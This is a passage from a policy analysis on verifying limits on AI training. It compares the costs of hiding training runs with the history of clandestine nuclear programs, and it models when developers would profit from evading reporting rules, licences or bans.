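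All three cases also come from a country where whistleblowers can reach a free press. Even there, Snowden took great personal risks. A state that imprisons leakers or threatens their families can expect a lower leak rate, but Grimes's data do not show how much lower. Such a state can also dismiss a leak as a lie. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that never led to official acceptance, including some that were probably false. A verifier would need a way to check an informant's story before acting on it.

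### False alarms

Verifiers can also suspect people who have done nothing wrong. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. A false alarm puts an innocent company through an intrusive search, and the verifier wastes an inspection and loses some credibility.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a country the size of the United States. Parshall tested a detector that looks for the regular pulses in electricity use that training causes. At one false alarm per power line per day, it would raise about 6 million a month across 200,000 lines. Reducing that to one a month nationwide would mean cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of about six million.

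A simpler test flags any customer whose monthly electricity use rises by a fifth and stays high for six months. Parshall tried this on 804 meters with no hidden chips, and it flagged 17. About 1.22 million American business accounts use at least as much power as a 16-chip site. If the test flagged the same share of these, inspectors would have about 26,000 innocent customers to visit, close to a full year of inspections for OSHA. Even if the test also caught all 298 sites of a 10^26 run, only about one in 90 visits would find hidden chips. The estimate is rough because most of the meters came from campuses. Also requiring electricity use to become steadier removed 13 of the 17 false alarms, but missed about half or more of the hidden sites that the simpler test had caught.

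False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly punished even if it complies, and would lose the same $400 million. Compliance now costs it $20 million on average, so the verifier needs a 24 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it, up from 20 percent. If innocent companies were punished as often as guilty ones, the penalty would give them no reason to comply.

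The usual way to handle possible false alarms is to investigate further before accusing anyone. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how inspection spacecraft could look for nuclear warheads in orbit, proposes a closer second inspection of every suspicious satellite. A verifier of AI training could start with electricity data, then check chip and payment records, and visit only the sites that still looked suspicious. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, announcing inspection procedures in advance can lead the other side to comply even when false alarms are possible.

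### Detection without a response

All these models assume that an evader loses something if detected. Between countries, that loss depends on the other side's willingness to respond. In Gan's game, the response is to end the pause and resume the race, which costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. With the example's payoffs, resuming recovers 1.2 in strategic value and loses 0.8, so the threat is credible. If each country valued survival itself, apart from any strategic advantage, three times as highly, the gain and loss would be equal. Above that, a country would do better not to respond. A country that is very afraid of AI may therefore be unable to deter a rival by threatening to race, and would need some other penalty.

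The response also has to come in time. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of a pause. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have more chips. Detection after ten months would be early enough in the first case but too late in the second.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of timely detection. After almost 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. These times depend on invented payoffs, but the problem would arise in any pause that lets computing capacity keep growing.

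Deterrence also leaves a country badly exposed if it has misjudged its rival. At the 32 percent threshold, a secret attempt has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of Gan's pause would require six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

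## What secrecy cost clandestine nuclear weapons programs

Nobody has yet caught a state hiding a large AI training run, so nobody knows how much efficiency a state would lose by hiding one. Nuclear history offers better evidence because several governments hid weapons programs for years, and defectors, inspectors and captured documents later revealed how much some of them had spent and how little they had achieved.

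Most clandestine nuclear weapons programs were evading a rule that resembles a ban on AI training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear work. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from specialized plants. Making either material takes many people and a lot of time, as the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained*, so searches for hidden programs focus on this stage.

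### Hiding as one strategy among several

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) distinguishes four ways states have pursued nuclear weapons. Hedgers assemble the technology but put off deciding whether to build a weapon. Sprinters build one openly and as fast as they can. States in "sheltered pursuit" have a superpower that tolerates or protects the program. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Israel in the 1960s as an example. Hiders work in secret because they expect an open program to bring sanctions or an attack.

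A 2024 review from the US National Defense University Press describes the choice as a decision tree. The branches depend on the threats a state faces, its alliances, whether its leaders agree, its vulnerability to intervention and whether a superpower will protect it. Sprinting is open only to states that others cannot easily stop.

In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says that hiding a nuclear weapons program forces "inefficiencies into the process" and gives other countries time to detect it. Iraq and Libya tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and failed, though North Korea succeeded.

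The cost of those inefficiencies is hard to estimate because most states that hid their programs could not have built a bomb openly. Other countries would have refused to sell them equipment or bombed the plant. A hidden program may cost far more than an open one and still be the cheapest available to that state. A developer evading a ban on AI training is in the same position.

Hedging would also work under an AI treaty. A state could keep its chips in monitored facilities, train models just below the limit and prepare to leave the treaty at short notice. It would lose almost no efficiency, and the verifier would find nothing illegal. Narang counts Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among the countries that have hedged, so a verifier that looks only for hidden chips could miss a common strategy.

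### Iraq's choice of an inefficient method

Iraq left the fullest record of what a clandestine nuclear program spent. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay, who took part in inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, put the program's total value at $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraqi officials told them that the secret effort began after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, which cost Iraq $750 million.

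Secrecy was one reason Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime bomb project that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called "old, expensive, energy-intensive". The equipment it required was in ordinary laboratory use, and no export rule covered it. Iraq rejected another method partly because its purchases might have attracted attention. Iraq also chose electromagnetic separation because it had cheap electricity to spare and wanted to train its own engineers.

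Iraq's main plant, at Tarmiya, cost an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy 500 kilometers away at Ash Sharqat. It had also considered putting nuclear facilities underground to protect them from air attack but, according to the Federation of American Scientists, gave up the idea because of the "prohibitive cost".

Electromagnetic separation was easier to conceal because intelligence agencies and independent experts had dismissed it as impractical, without considering how much modern electronics could improve it. Tarmiya also lacked the air defenses and rings of fences that analysts would expect around an important site. Someone looking for illegal AI training could make a similar mistake by watching only for the newest chips, when an evader might prefer older ones.

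The IAEA inspected two declared reactors at Tuwaitha, one of the main research sites of Iraq's program, while Iraqi scientists carried out secret enrichment work elsewhere in the complex. The inspectors' job was to account for declared nuclear material, and no government asked them to look further. An inspector of AI data centers who checked only declared training runs would likewise miss undeclared ones.

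Tarmiya was discovered partly by chance. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which confirmed the building's importance. American bombers later destroyed Tarmiya and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat. Because Iraq had reused the design, anyone who understood the first plant could recognize the second. An evader with dozens of identical rooms would face the same risk.

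After the Gulf War, an engineer defected and described Iraq's project. In June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying equipment out through the back. In September, they found the program's records in Baghdad, across the street from hotels where inspection teams had stayed for months.

### Six hidden projects compared

Most of the other well-known cases involve centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are now the usual way to enrich uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges* describes how A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from a European company in the 1970s and later supplied several countries through a secret network.

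The years in the table run from the start of the hidden work to its public exposure. Every entry in the third column is a judgment, because nobody has published accounts that separate the cost of secrecy from other costs.

| Program | What the state hid | What openness might have saved | Years hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | Two large plants and their research sites | Much of a $2–3 billion plant and its copy, if Iraq could have bought better technology | About 9 (1982–1991) | War, a defector and surprise inspections |
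| Iran, Natanz | Underground halls planned for about 50,000 centrifuges | Black-market purchases | About 2 for the site, 15 for the whole effort | An exiled opposition group, 2002 |
| Iran, Fordow | A mountain site for about 3,000 centrifuges | Tunneling and the limits on size | 2 to 3 | Western intelligence, 2009 |
| Libya | Centrifuge equipment from the Khan network | Middlemen's profits and incomplete deliveries | About 6 | Intelligence on the network and a seized shipment, 2003 |
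| Syria | A reactor in the eastern desert | Probably little money, but inspectors would have watched an open reactor | About 6 | Israeli intelligence, 2007 |
| South Africa | Six finished weapons | Unclear, since it joined the NPT only in 1991 | About 14 | The government's own announcement, 1993 |

Routine IAEA inspections did not provide the first evidence in any of these cases. Kemp told MIT News that the best information about Iran's program came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections. Inspectors were most useful after someone had told them where to look.

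All six secrets lasted at least about as long as the 740-day training run in Rahman's simulation, and most lasted much longer. If AI verifiers were no faster, many hidden runs would finish before anyone exposed them. But public exposure often comes well after discovery. American officials had followed the construction at Fordow for some time before they announced it, and a Soviet satellite had spotted a South African test site in 1977.

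Fordow is the closest parallel to a small AI site. Its planned capacity was about 6 percent of Natanz's, which made it easier to hide but too small to fuel a power station. When Western leaders revealed it, they cited its size as evidence that it had no peaceful purpose. Several small rooms of AI chips would raise the same suspicion.

Concealment makes a site harder to find, but it can also leave the site undefended once it is found. Syria put no visible air defenses around its reactor because they would have drawn attention, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in a single night.

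### Damage to management and science

Some hidden programs did much better than others, and money does not explain the difference. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), which draws on archives and interviews with scientists and officials from Iraq and Libya, concludes that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Libya's program failed repeatedly over three decades. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* summarizes Braut-Hegghammer's main explanation as state capacity, meaning a government's ability to organize and supervise a large technical project.

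Progress at Tarmiya is consistent with her estimate for Iraq. The plant had room for 70 separating machines, and Iraqi engineers began installing them in January 1990 at about one a month. At that rate they would have finished in late 1995. Davis and Kay thought Iraq could have had enough material for a first bomb sooner, within 18 to 30 months. But when the war began, only eight machines were working, and the plant had produced no significant amount of weapons-grade uranium.

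Secrecy probably makes weak management worse. A hidden project can't ask outside scientists to check its results, and it has to recruit from a small pool of trusted people. A leader must rely on the people spending the money to report whether it is well spent. These are only reasons to expect damage. Iraq and Libya had weak institutions in other fields too, so their failures can't be used to measure the harm from secrecy alone.

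The evidence is clearer for secret purchases. Kemp argues in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (ed. Sokolski, 2014) that Khan's help was often worth little. The drawings Khan brought to Pakistan were incomplete and described a centrifuge that was difficult to make. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster by developing a simpler design itself. Khan later sold the same design to Libya and Iran. Much like the buyers of smuggled servers in Shenzhen, his customers had no court to complain to and no rival supplier to tell them what was missing.

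Later weapons projects also took longer and failed more often. Every dedicated project that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by the early 2010s, and those took about 17 years. The NPT made secrecy more important in that period, but export controls, military attacks and weaker institutions in the states that started later could also explain the difference. South Africa's success suggests that a capable organization can work in secret without ruinous delay.

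Rahman's estimates cover only hardware, so they include none of this. If a training run failed, an evader's engineers might be unable to describe the problem to anyone outside. An experienced AI company would cope better than a new state laboratory with isolated staff. If a government had to build such a team in secret, organizational problems might delay it more than inefficient synchronization.

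### Cheaper concealment with centrifuges

Iraq made large sacrifices to use a method that attracted little suspicion. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that states no longer have to make such sacrifices, because nearly all of them could now build a basic centrifuge plant without foreign help or controlled goods. Such a plant would also be very hard to detect.

Kemp's article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) compares the American wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would need a few engineers and a few dozen technicians, fit in a school cafeteria and cost as little as $20 million. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives a small plant's floor area as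 about 500 square meters and its power draw as about 200 kilowatts.

The next table compares these plants with the training runs in Rahman's simulation. For the runs, the power figures are based on an assumed 30 kilowatts per site, including cooling, and the costs cover only hardware.

| | Result | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya | One or two bombs a year, as designed | Up to 175 megawatts | $2–3 billion |
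| Small centrifuge plant | One bomb a year | 0.2 megawatts | $20 million |
| Training run at 2 sites | 10^24 FLOP | 0.06 megawatts | $1.6 million |
| Training run at 34 sites | 10^25 FLOP | 1 megawatt | $31 million |
| Training run at 4,706 sites | 10^26 FLOP | Up to 140 megawatts | $3.8 billion |

For each bomb's worth of yearly output, Tarmiya cost roughly 50 to 150 times as much as Kemp's small plant. Adjusting for inflation since 1990 would widen the gap. But Tarmiya's figure includes buildings and chemical facilities for a whole industrial complex, while Kemp's is a minimum for a plant that nobody has priced in practice. Still, a determined state accepted a very inefficient route, perhaps as inefficient as the 4,706-site run, which costs about 180 times as much as an equally good cluster.

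Centrifuges removed much of that penalty because the more efficient plants were also smaller. Small AI training clusters can also be efficient. A single cluster drawing 200 kilowatts would have about 100 H100s and could reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five months, without the efficiency losses of dispersing the hardware. The trade-off between stealth and efficiency is steep only for an evader who wants far more compute or must keep every room within the registration threshold.

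In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant could be "simply housed" and that nothing about its operation would easily reveal it. The United States persuaded its allies to classify their centrifuge research, but it had already published most of the basic information. Within a decade, nine countries had successful centrifuge programs. Methods for training AI models across distant sites are also already public, so it is probably too late to restrict them.

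Kemp's historical evidence is strong evidence that centrifuges are easy to develop, but weaker evidence that they are easy to hide. Fourteen of the 20 countries he studied developed suitable centrifuges without foreign assistance, and independent programs took about two years on average to get a design ready for mass production. Many of these programs, including those in Australia, Italy and Sweden, had no need to hide a weapons program from inspectors. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how long a secret program would take, and building centrifuges is only one part of making a bomb.

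Kemp accepts that poor organization still limits some states. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples, and adds that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls might therefore delay a badly run program even if they could not stop a well-run one. For other states, he recommends addressing the reasons they want weapons, such as threats to their security and the prestige of having a bomb.

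### Iran from 2025 to late 2026

Iran's case shows how quickly a verifier can lose track of something it has already counted. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in bombs. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

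A second war began in February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June, and the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But by mid-November, the inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

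Iran argues that the United States could use information from inspections to plan further attacks. It also points to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports. Such rewards may bring in informants, but they conflict with inspections, another method of verification, because they give a government a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

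Satellites can still detect construction at underground sites. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, a site up to 100 meters underground near Natanz. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in the fall of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Iran says there is no nuclear activity at the site, but it has not let the IAEA in to check.

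In late November, analysts announced that they had found another buried complex in Iran, near Behjatabad. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that construction was visible from December 2025 and that the finished site could cover about 19 square miles. Iran is one of the most closely watched countries in the world, yet the public learned of the project almost a year after construction became visible. The site's purpose is still unknown. The analysts could not rule out a nuclear purpose, but another expert thought it looked like a missile base.

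Deep tunnels protect equipment from bombs and hide what is inside, but the digging is hard to hide. A state that put a data center in a mountain would face the same trade-off. It would also have to remove the chips' heat, which might help an observer distinguish the data center from a missile base.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kemp's case against supply controls depends on countries being able to make their own centrifuges. Very few can make advanced AI chips, so a chip registry could control new supply much better than export rules controlled centrifuges. An evader without its own chip factories is more like Khan's customers, who depended on a few sellers and lost their supply when intelligence agencies exposed the network.

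The advantage is smaller for chips that already exist, because outsiders cannot trace the owners of many of them. The chips also have ordinary uses, so the owner of 100 H100s can say that they run a chatbot, whereas a country with a hidden hall of centrifuges would struggle to give an innocent explanation. Factories mass-produce the chips, so an evader does not need the years of development that gave intelligence agencies time to notice Iraq's program.

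Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical material. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. After South Africa joined the NPT, inspectors could compare its uranium with the plant's production records. AI training leaves no comparable residue, so a verifier would have to rely on records from the chips or the data center. But *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* notes that no robust system is in use for finding hidden nuclear programs through environmental traces.

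Discovering a secret program late is less useful with AI, because the evader can copy a finished model. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts that when Libya gave up its program, most of its equipment went to the United States. Libya could not use that equipment again. Confiscating an evader's chips would stop further training but would not remove copies of a model it had already trained. A hidden copy resembles a small stockpile of bomb material, which needs few people and gives off few signals. The National Academies consider a leak from someone who knows about such a stockpile the surest way to discover it.

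Delay, however, hurts an AI evader more than a state secretly building a bomb. A bomb of 1945 design would still be a formidable weapon today, so a state can spend 17 years building one and still get most of what it wanted. A model two years behind the frontier has lost much of its value, unless a worldwide ban has held everyone else back too, in which case the evader's position would be closer to that of the nuclear state.

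### Programs that nobody found

The table of nuclear cases leaves out any program that is still secret, so it cannot show what share of hidden programs get caught. If five programs came to light and another five may have stayed secret, the detection rate could be either 100 percent or 50 percent.

The historical record probably also overstates the cost of secrecy, because it omits any programs that were never discovered. Outsiders are more likely to notice programs that are large, expensive and badly run. A cheap, competent program might have stayed hidden, or its government might have quietly closed it before anyone knew. The billions Iraq spent are therefore a poor guide to the minimum a careful program would have to spend to stay hidden.

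Only so many successful nuclear weapons programs could have remained unknown, because an arsenal deters enemies only if they know or suspect that it exists. Most states that build one therefore eventually test it, announce it or let others find out. But the owner of a secret AI model could use it for research, intelligence or cyberattacks while denying that it existed, so a lack of known cases would be weaker evidence that nobody had cheated than it is for nuclear weapons.

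## When evasion pays under reporting rules, licences and bans

States that hid nuclear programs accepted enormous waste because a bomb was worth more to them than the money. A developer hiding a training run makes the same kind of calculation. Evasion pays only if

*M* − *X* − *A* − *pF* > *W*

*M* is the value of the hidden model to the evader, *X* is the extra cost of training it in hidden form and *A* is the acquisition premium. As before, *p* is the probability of discovery and *F* is the punishment. *W* is what the developer would gain by obeying the rule, after compliance costs. This is the first section's inequality with the extra cost *E* split into *X* and *A*, except that any loss of quality now lowers *M* instead.

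The type of rule mostly affects *W*, which is nearly as high as *M* under a reporting rule and far lower under a ban.

### Fines and compliance costs under reporting rules

California's SB 53 has small penalties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties for large developers according to severity, up to $1 million per violation, and lets only the state's Attorney General sue for them. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the developer's own safety framework. A concealed run could involve several of these, so the total might reach a few million dollars.

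Fines under the EU AI Act can be far larger. A developer of general-purpose models can owe 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

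Published estimates of compliance costs are rough. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines how companies might get around the EU law, cites estimates of up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of development costs. Neither figure is specific to frontier models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a working paper that drew on the testing of GPT-4, says its estimates have "significant limitations". The table below uses 17 percent for both laws, which probably overstates what an evader would save. It applies that rate to the cost of the hardware for a single cluster that could train an equally good model.

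| | SB 53, 4,706 small sites | EU AI Act, 34 small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the hidden run | $3.8 billion | $31 million |
| Hardware for an equally good lawful run | $21 million | $6.4 million |
| Extra training cost, *X* | $3.78 billion | $25 million |
| Acquisition premium at double the usual price, *A* | $3.8 billion | $31 million |
| Compliance cost avoided | $3.6 million | $1.1 million |
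| Net loss from evading, before any fine | $7.6 billion | $55 million |

Compliance would have to cost about 2,000 times as much in California, and 50 times as much in Europe, before hiding in small sites broke even. Even if staff and data raised the total cost of development to ten times that of the hardware, avoiding compliance would save only $36 million in California and $11 million in Europe. The break-even figures assume that hardware costs twice the American price, as it did in China in mid-2026. At five times the American price, which sellers were asking by November, the evader would lose about $19 billion in California and $150 million in Europe. Buying openly would avoid the premium, but the evader would still lose $3.8 billion in California or $24 million in Europe.

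Evading the rules to avoid a fine does not pay, even with a cheaper design. The 124-site run, which crosses California's threshold but produces a poor model, still costs 100 times the maximum fine for one violation.

A developer could instead train in an ordinary data center and report a false figure. *X* and *A* would then be close to zero, and only the fine would offset what the developer saved by not complying. The next table gives the probability of discovery needed to deter such a developer, assuming regulators always impose the maximum fine. Amounts are in dollars for California and euros for the EU.

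| Compliance cost avoided | SB 53, one violation (1 million) | EU, minimum cap (15 million) | EU, turnover of €20 billion (600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 40% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 4 million | Cannot deter | 27% | 0.7% |
| 40 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 6.7% |

European fines can deter a large company even if regulators rarely catch anyone. California's fine is capped at $1 million per violation, an example of Becker's capped punishment, so a developer that saves more than that per violation profits even if discovery is certain.

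Developers have other reasons to comply with SB 53. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a company that lies about its models can owe damages under consumer protection and advertising law. The company could also lose customers and staff. Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests that at least one large developer considered the burden acceptable.

Employees are the most likely source of discovery. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. But the Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and in a dispersed run, many of the electricians, installers and repair workers who saw the equipment would be contractors. Rahman recommends paying people who report unauthorized training, on the model of the Stop Stealing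 Our Chips Act. The US Senate has passed that bill, which would reward reports of chip export violations.

Reporting duties have generally been light. The lapsed American proposal of 2024 would have required no more than 15 companies to email a quarterly notice, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. A federal bill drafted in June 2026 would again set the penalty at $1 million per violation but would add outside audits, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The audits would probably deter misreporting more than the fine would, because an auditor with access to a company's computing records could check its figures.

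Compliance may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will take over some of the work of complying, and suggests that legislators could delay a rule until AI can do most of that work. Automation would further reduce the savings from evading a reporting rule, but not the cost of obeying a ban.

### Staying just under a threshold

A developer that dislikes a rule can also train a slightly smaller model. Unlike evasion, this is legal and usually much cheaper. The table compares Rahman's hidden runs with single-cluster runs that stop just short of each threshold, again assuming that a million dollars of hardware performs about 10^24 operations in 740 days.

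| Rule | Lawful run: quality-adjusted compute | Hardware | Hidden run: quality-adjusted compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal | 10^24 | $1 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $10 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | $100 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Under both enacted laws, the lawful model would be better and cheaper, because a dispersed run wastes most of the operations that count toward the threshold. Under the treaty, the evader would get 30 percent more effective training than the lawful developer, although the lawful developer would need approval and monitoring. A developer has little reason to break the rule unless it wants to go far beyond a threshold or can hide a large cluster.

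For a company at the frontier, staying under a threshold means falling behind. If training methods improve sixfold a year, cutting a run from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP sets a developer back by about 15 months, and cutting it to 10^25 by about two and a half years. A company that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would lose only about five weeks' progress by staying under California's threshold of 10^26. Staying under a threshold is therefore mainly attractive to developers whose planned runs are already close to it.

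*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. When compliance costs are high and fines are heavy, companies have an incentive to escape as many requirements as they can while keeping to the letter of the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that some will find "creative ways" to count compute. Others might outsource part of the work or move it to a country with weaker rules. The article also reports estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Even a law that counts the compute used for these improvements may miss their effect, because they can require relatively little of it.

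Legislators have tried to make thresholds harder to sidestep:

- The European Commission can place a model under the stricter rules even if it is below 10^25 FLOP, if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add later substantial modifications to the original run when applying its threshold of 10^26. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also cover a developer as soon as training began.
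- California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. As compute got cheaper, a developer could have performed more operations before the law applied.

These rules don't work without agreement on how to count compute. A developer with a defensible method that puts its model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a 10^26 threshold, has no need to hide anything. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting compute.

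### Revenue and internal use

A company earns money from a model by selling access to it, which is hard to do in secret. Customers would compare the model with its competitors and ask who made it, and the income would appear in the company's accounts. The company would also need chips to run the model. Rahman cites an estimate that developers usually use about as much compute to run a model over its lifetime as to train it, to within a factor of ten. An evader serving customers on that scale might have to hide a second set of chips as large as the first.

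A developer could sell the model openly and lie only about how much compute went into it. Outside testers would see what the model could do but could not work out its training compute precisely, because training methods differ so much in efficiency. This evasion is plausible under a reporting rule, but it fails where the regulator can act on capabilities alone, as the European Commission can.

*M* can still be large if an organisation uses a hidden model only internally, because it would not need customers for the model. An investment firm could trade on the model's forecasts, and a state could use it for cyberattacks or intelligence. An AI company could use it to speed up research, then release a lawful product that benefited from the work.

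The Californian law only partly covers this. Developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to the state. But according to the Assembly analysis, these summaries are confidential, so outsiders who might notice that a model was missing will not see them.

### Licences and the price of delay

In 2026 the United States developed something close to a licensing system without passing a licensing law. Roll Call reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, under which agencies can get access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which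 returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

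An evader would be trying to escape delay or refusal. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $1 billion in profit during the year before something better replaces it. The figures are invented, but they show which entries matter:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit without a licence requirement | $1,000 million |
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $82 million |
| Average cost of a 5 percent chance of refusal | $46 million |
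| Value of complying, *W* | $872 million |

Avoiding the licence would be worth $128 million to the company if it could still sell the model. But releasing the model requires approval, and a release is public. If the company keeps the model hidden, it gives up $872 million in expected sales, so internal use would have to be worth more than that even before counting the cost of concealment. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, makes approval a condition of release, so a company could apparently train a model and use it internally without hiding.

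The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft, would close that gap by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. A company could then gain by using a model for its own research before the evaluators had cleared it. It could do this in its own data centers, without hidden sites, but it would have to deceive officials working inside the company. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. A company that expected to automate its research might value escaping that limit far more than avoiding a month's delay. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

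How quickly the regulator works also affects the incentive to cheat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute objects that the requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. But the deadline also caps what a developer could gain by evading evaluation. Under a law that requires approval, a slow regulator causes longer delays, which increase the reward for evasion.

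### A ban

Under a ban, a developer that complies does not train the model, so the cost of evasion is the whole cost of the hidden run, not just the extra cost of hiding it. The benefit is everything the model would add to what the developer can lawfully use.

That addition may be smaller than it seems, because the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using current AI. Rahman's two-site run, which barely exceeds the treaty's limit, uses about a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since 2025. If methods improved by 50 percent a year under the treaty, the evader would need almost three years of progress to make up the difference. A run this small would therefore usually produce a worse model than those people could lawfully use. It could still be worthwhile for a specialized model, such as one trained on biological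 data, because such models can be dangerous with much less compute.

To match the best existing general models, an evader would need a training run on the scale of the 2026 frontier. The middle column below uses Parshall's estimate of the number of small sites, with fast internet connections, and Rahman's hardware prices.

| | Two small sites | 33,838 small sites | One hidden state facility |
|---|---|---|---|
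| Training run (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| H100s | 32 | 541,000 | about 20,000 |
| Hardware at ordinary prices | $1.6 million | $27 billion | $1 billion |
| Premium at double the price | $1.6 million | $27 billion | None if the state diverts its own chips |
| Compared with models already in use | Weaker | Similar to the 2026 frontier | Similar to the 2026 frontier |

The private evader in the middle column would need more chips than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China in 2025. It could not buy that many at only double the price, and random inspections would find it almost immediately. Few private organizations could pay $54 billion, and those that could pay it already own large data centers that a verifier would be watching.

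A state can put the same run in a single building for about a thirtieth of the private evader's hardware cost. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a verifier could not rule out the existence of such a building. Rahman also rates some countermeasures lower against states than against private evaders. Whistleblower programs drop from "high" to "low", and a chip registry with location checks drops from "high" to "medium". Challenge inspections rate "medium" against both.

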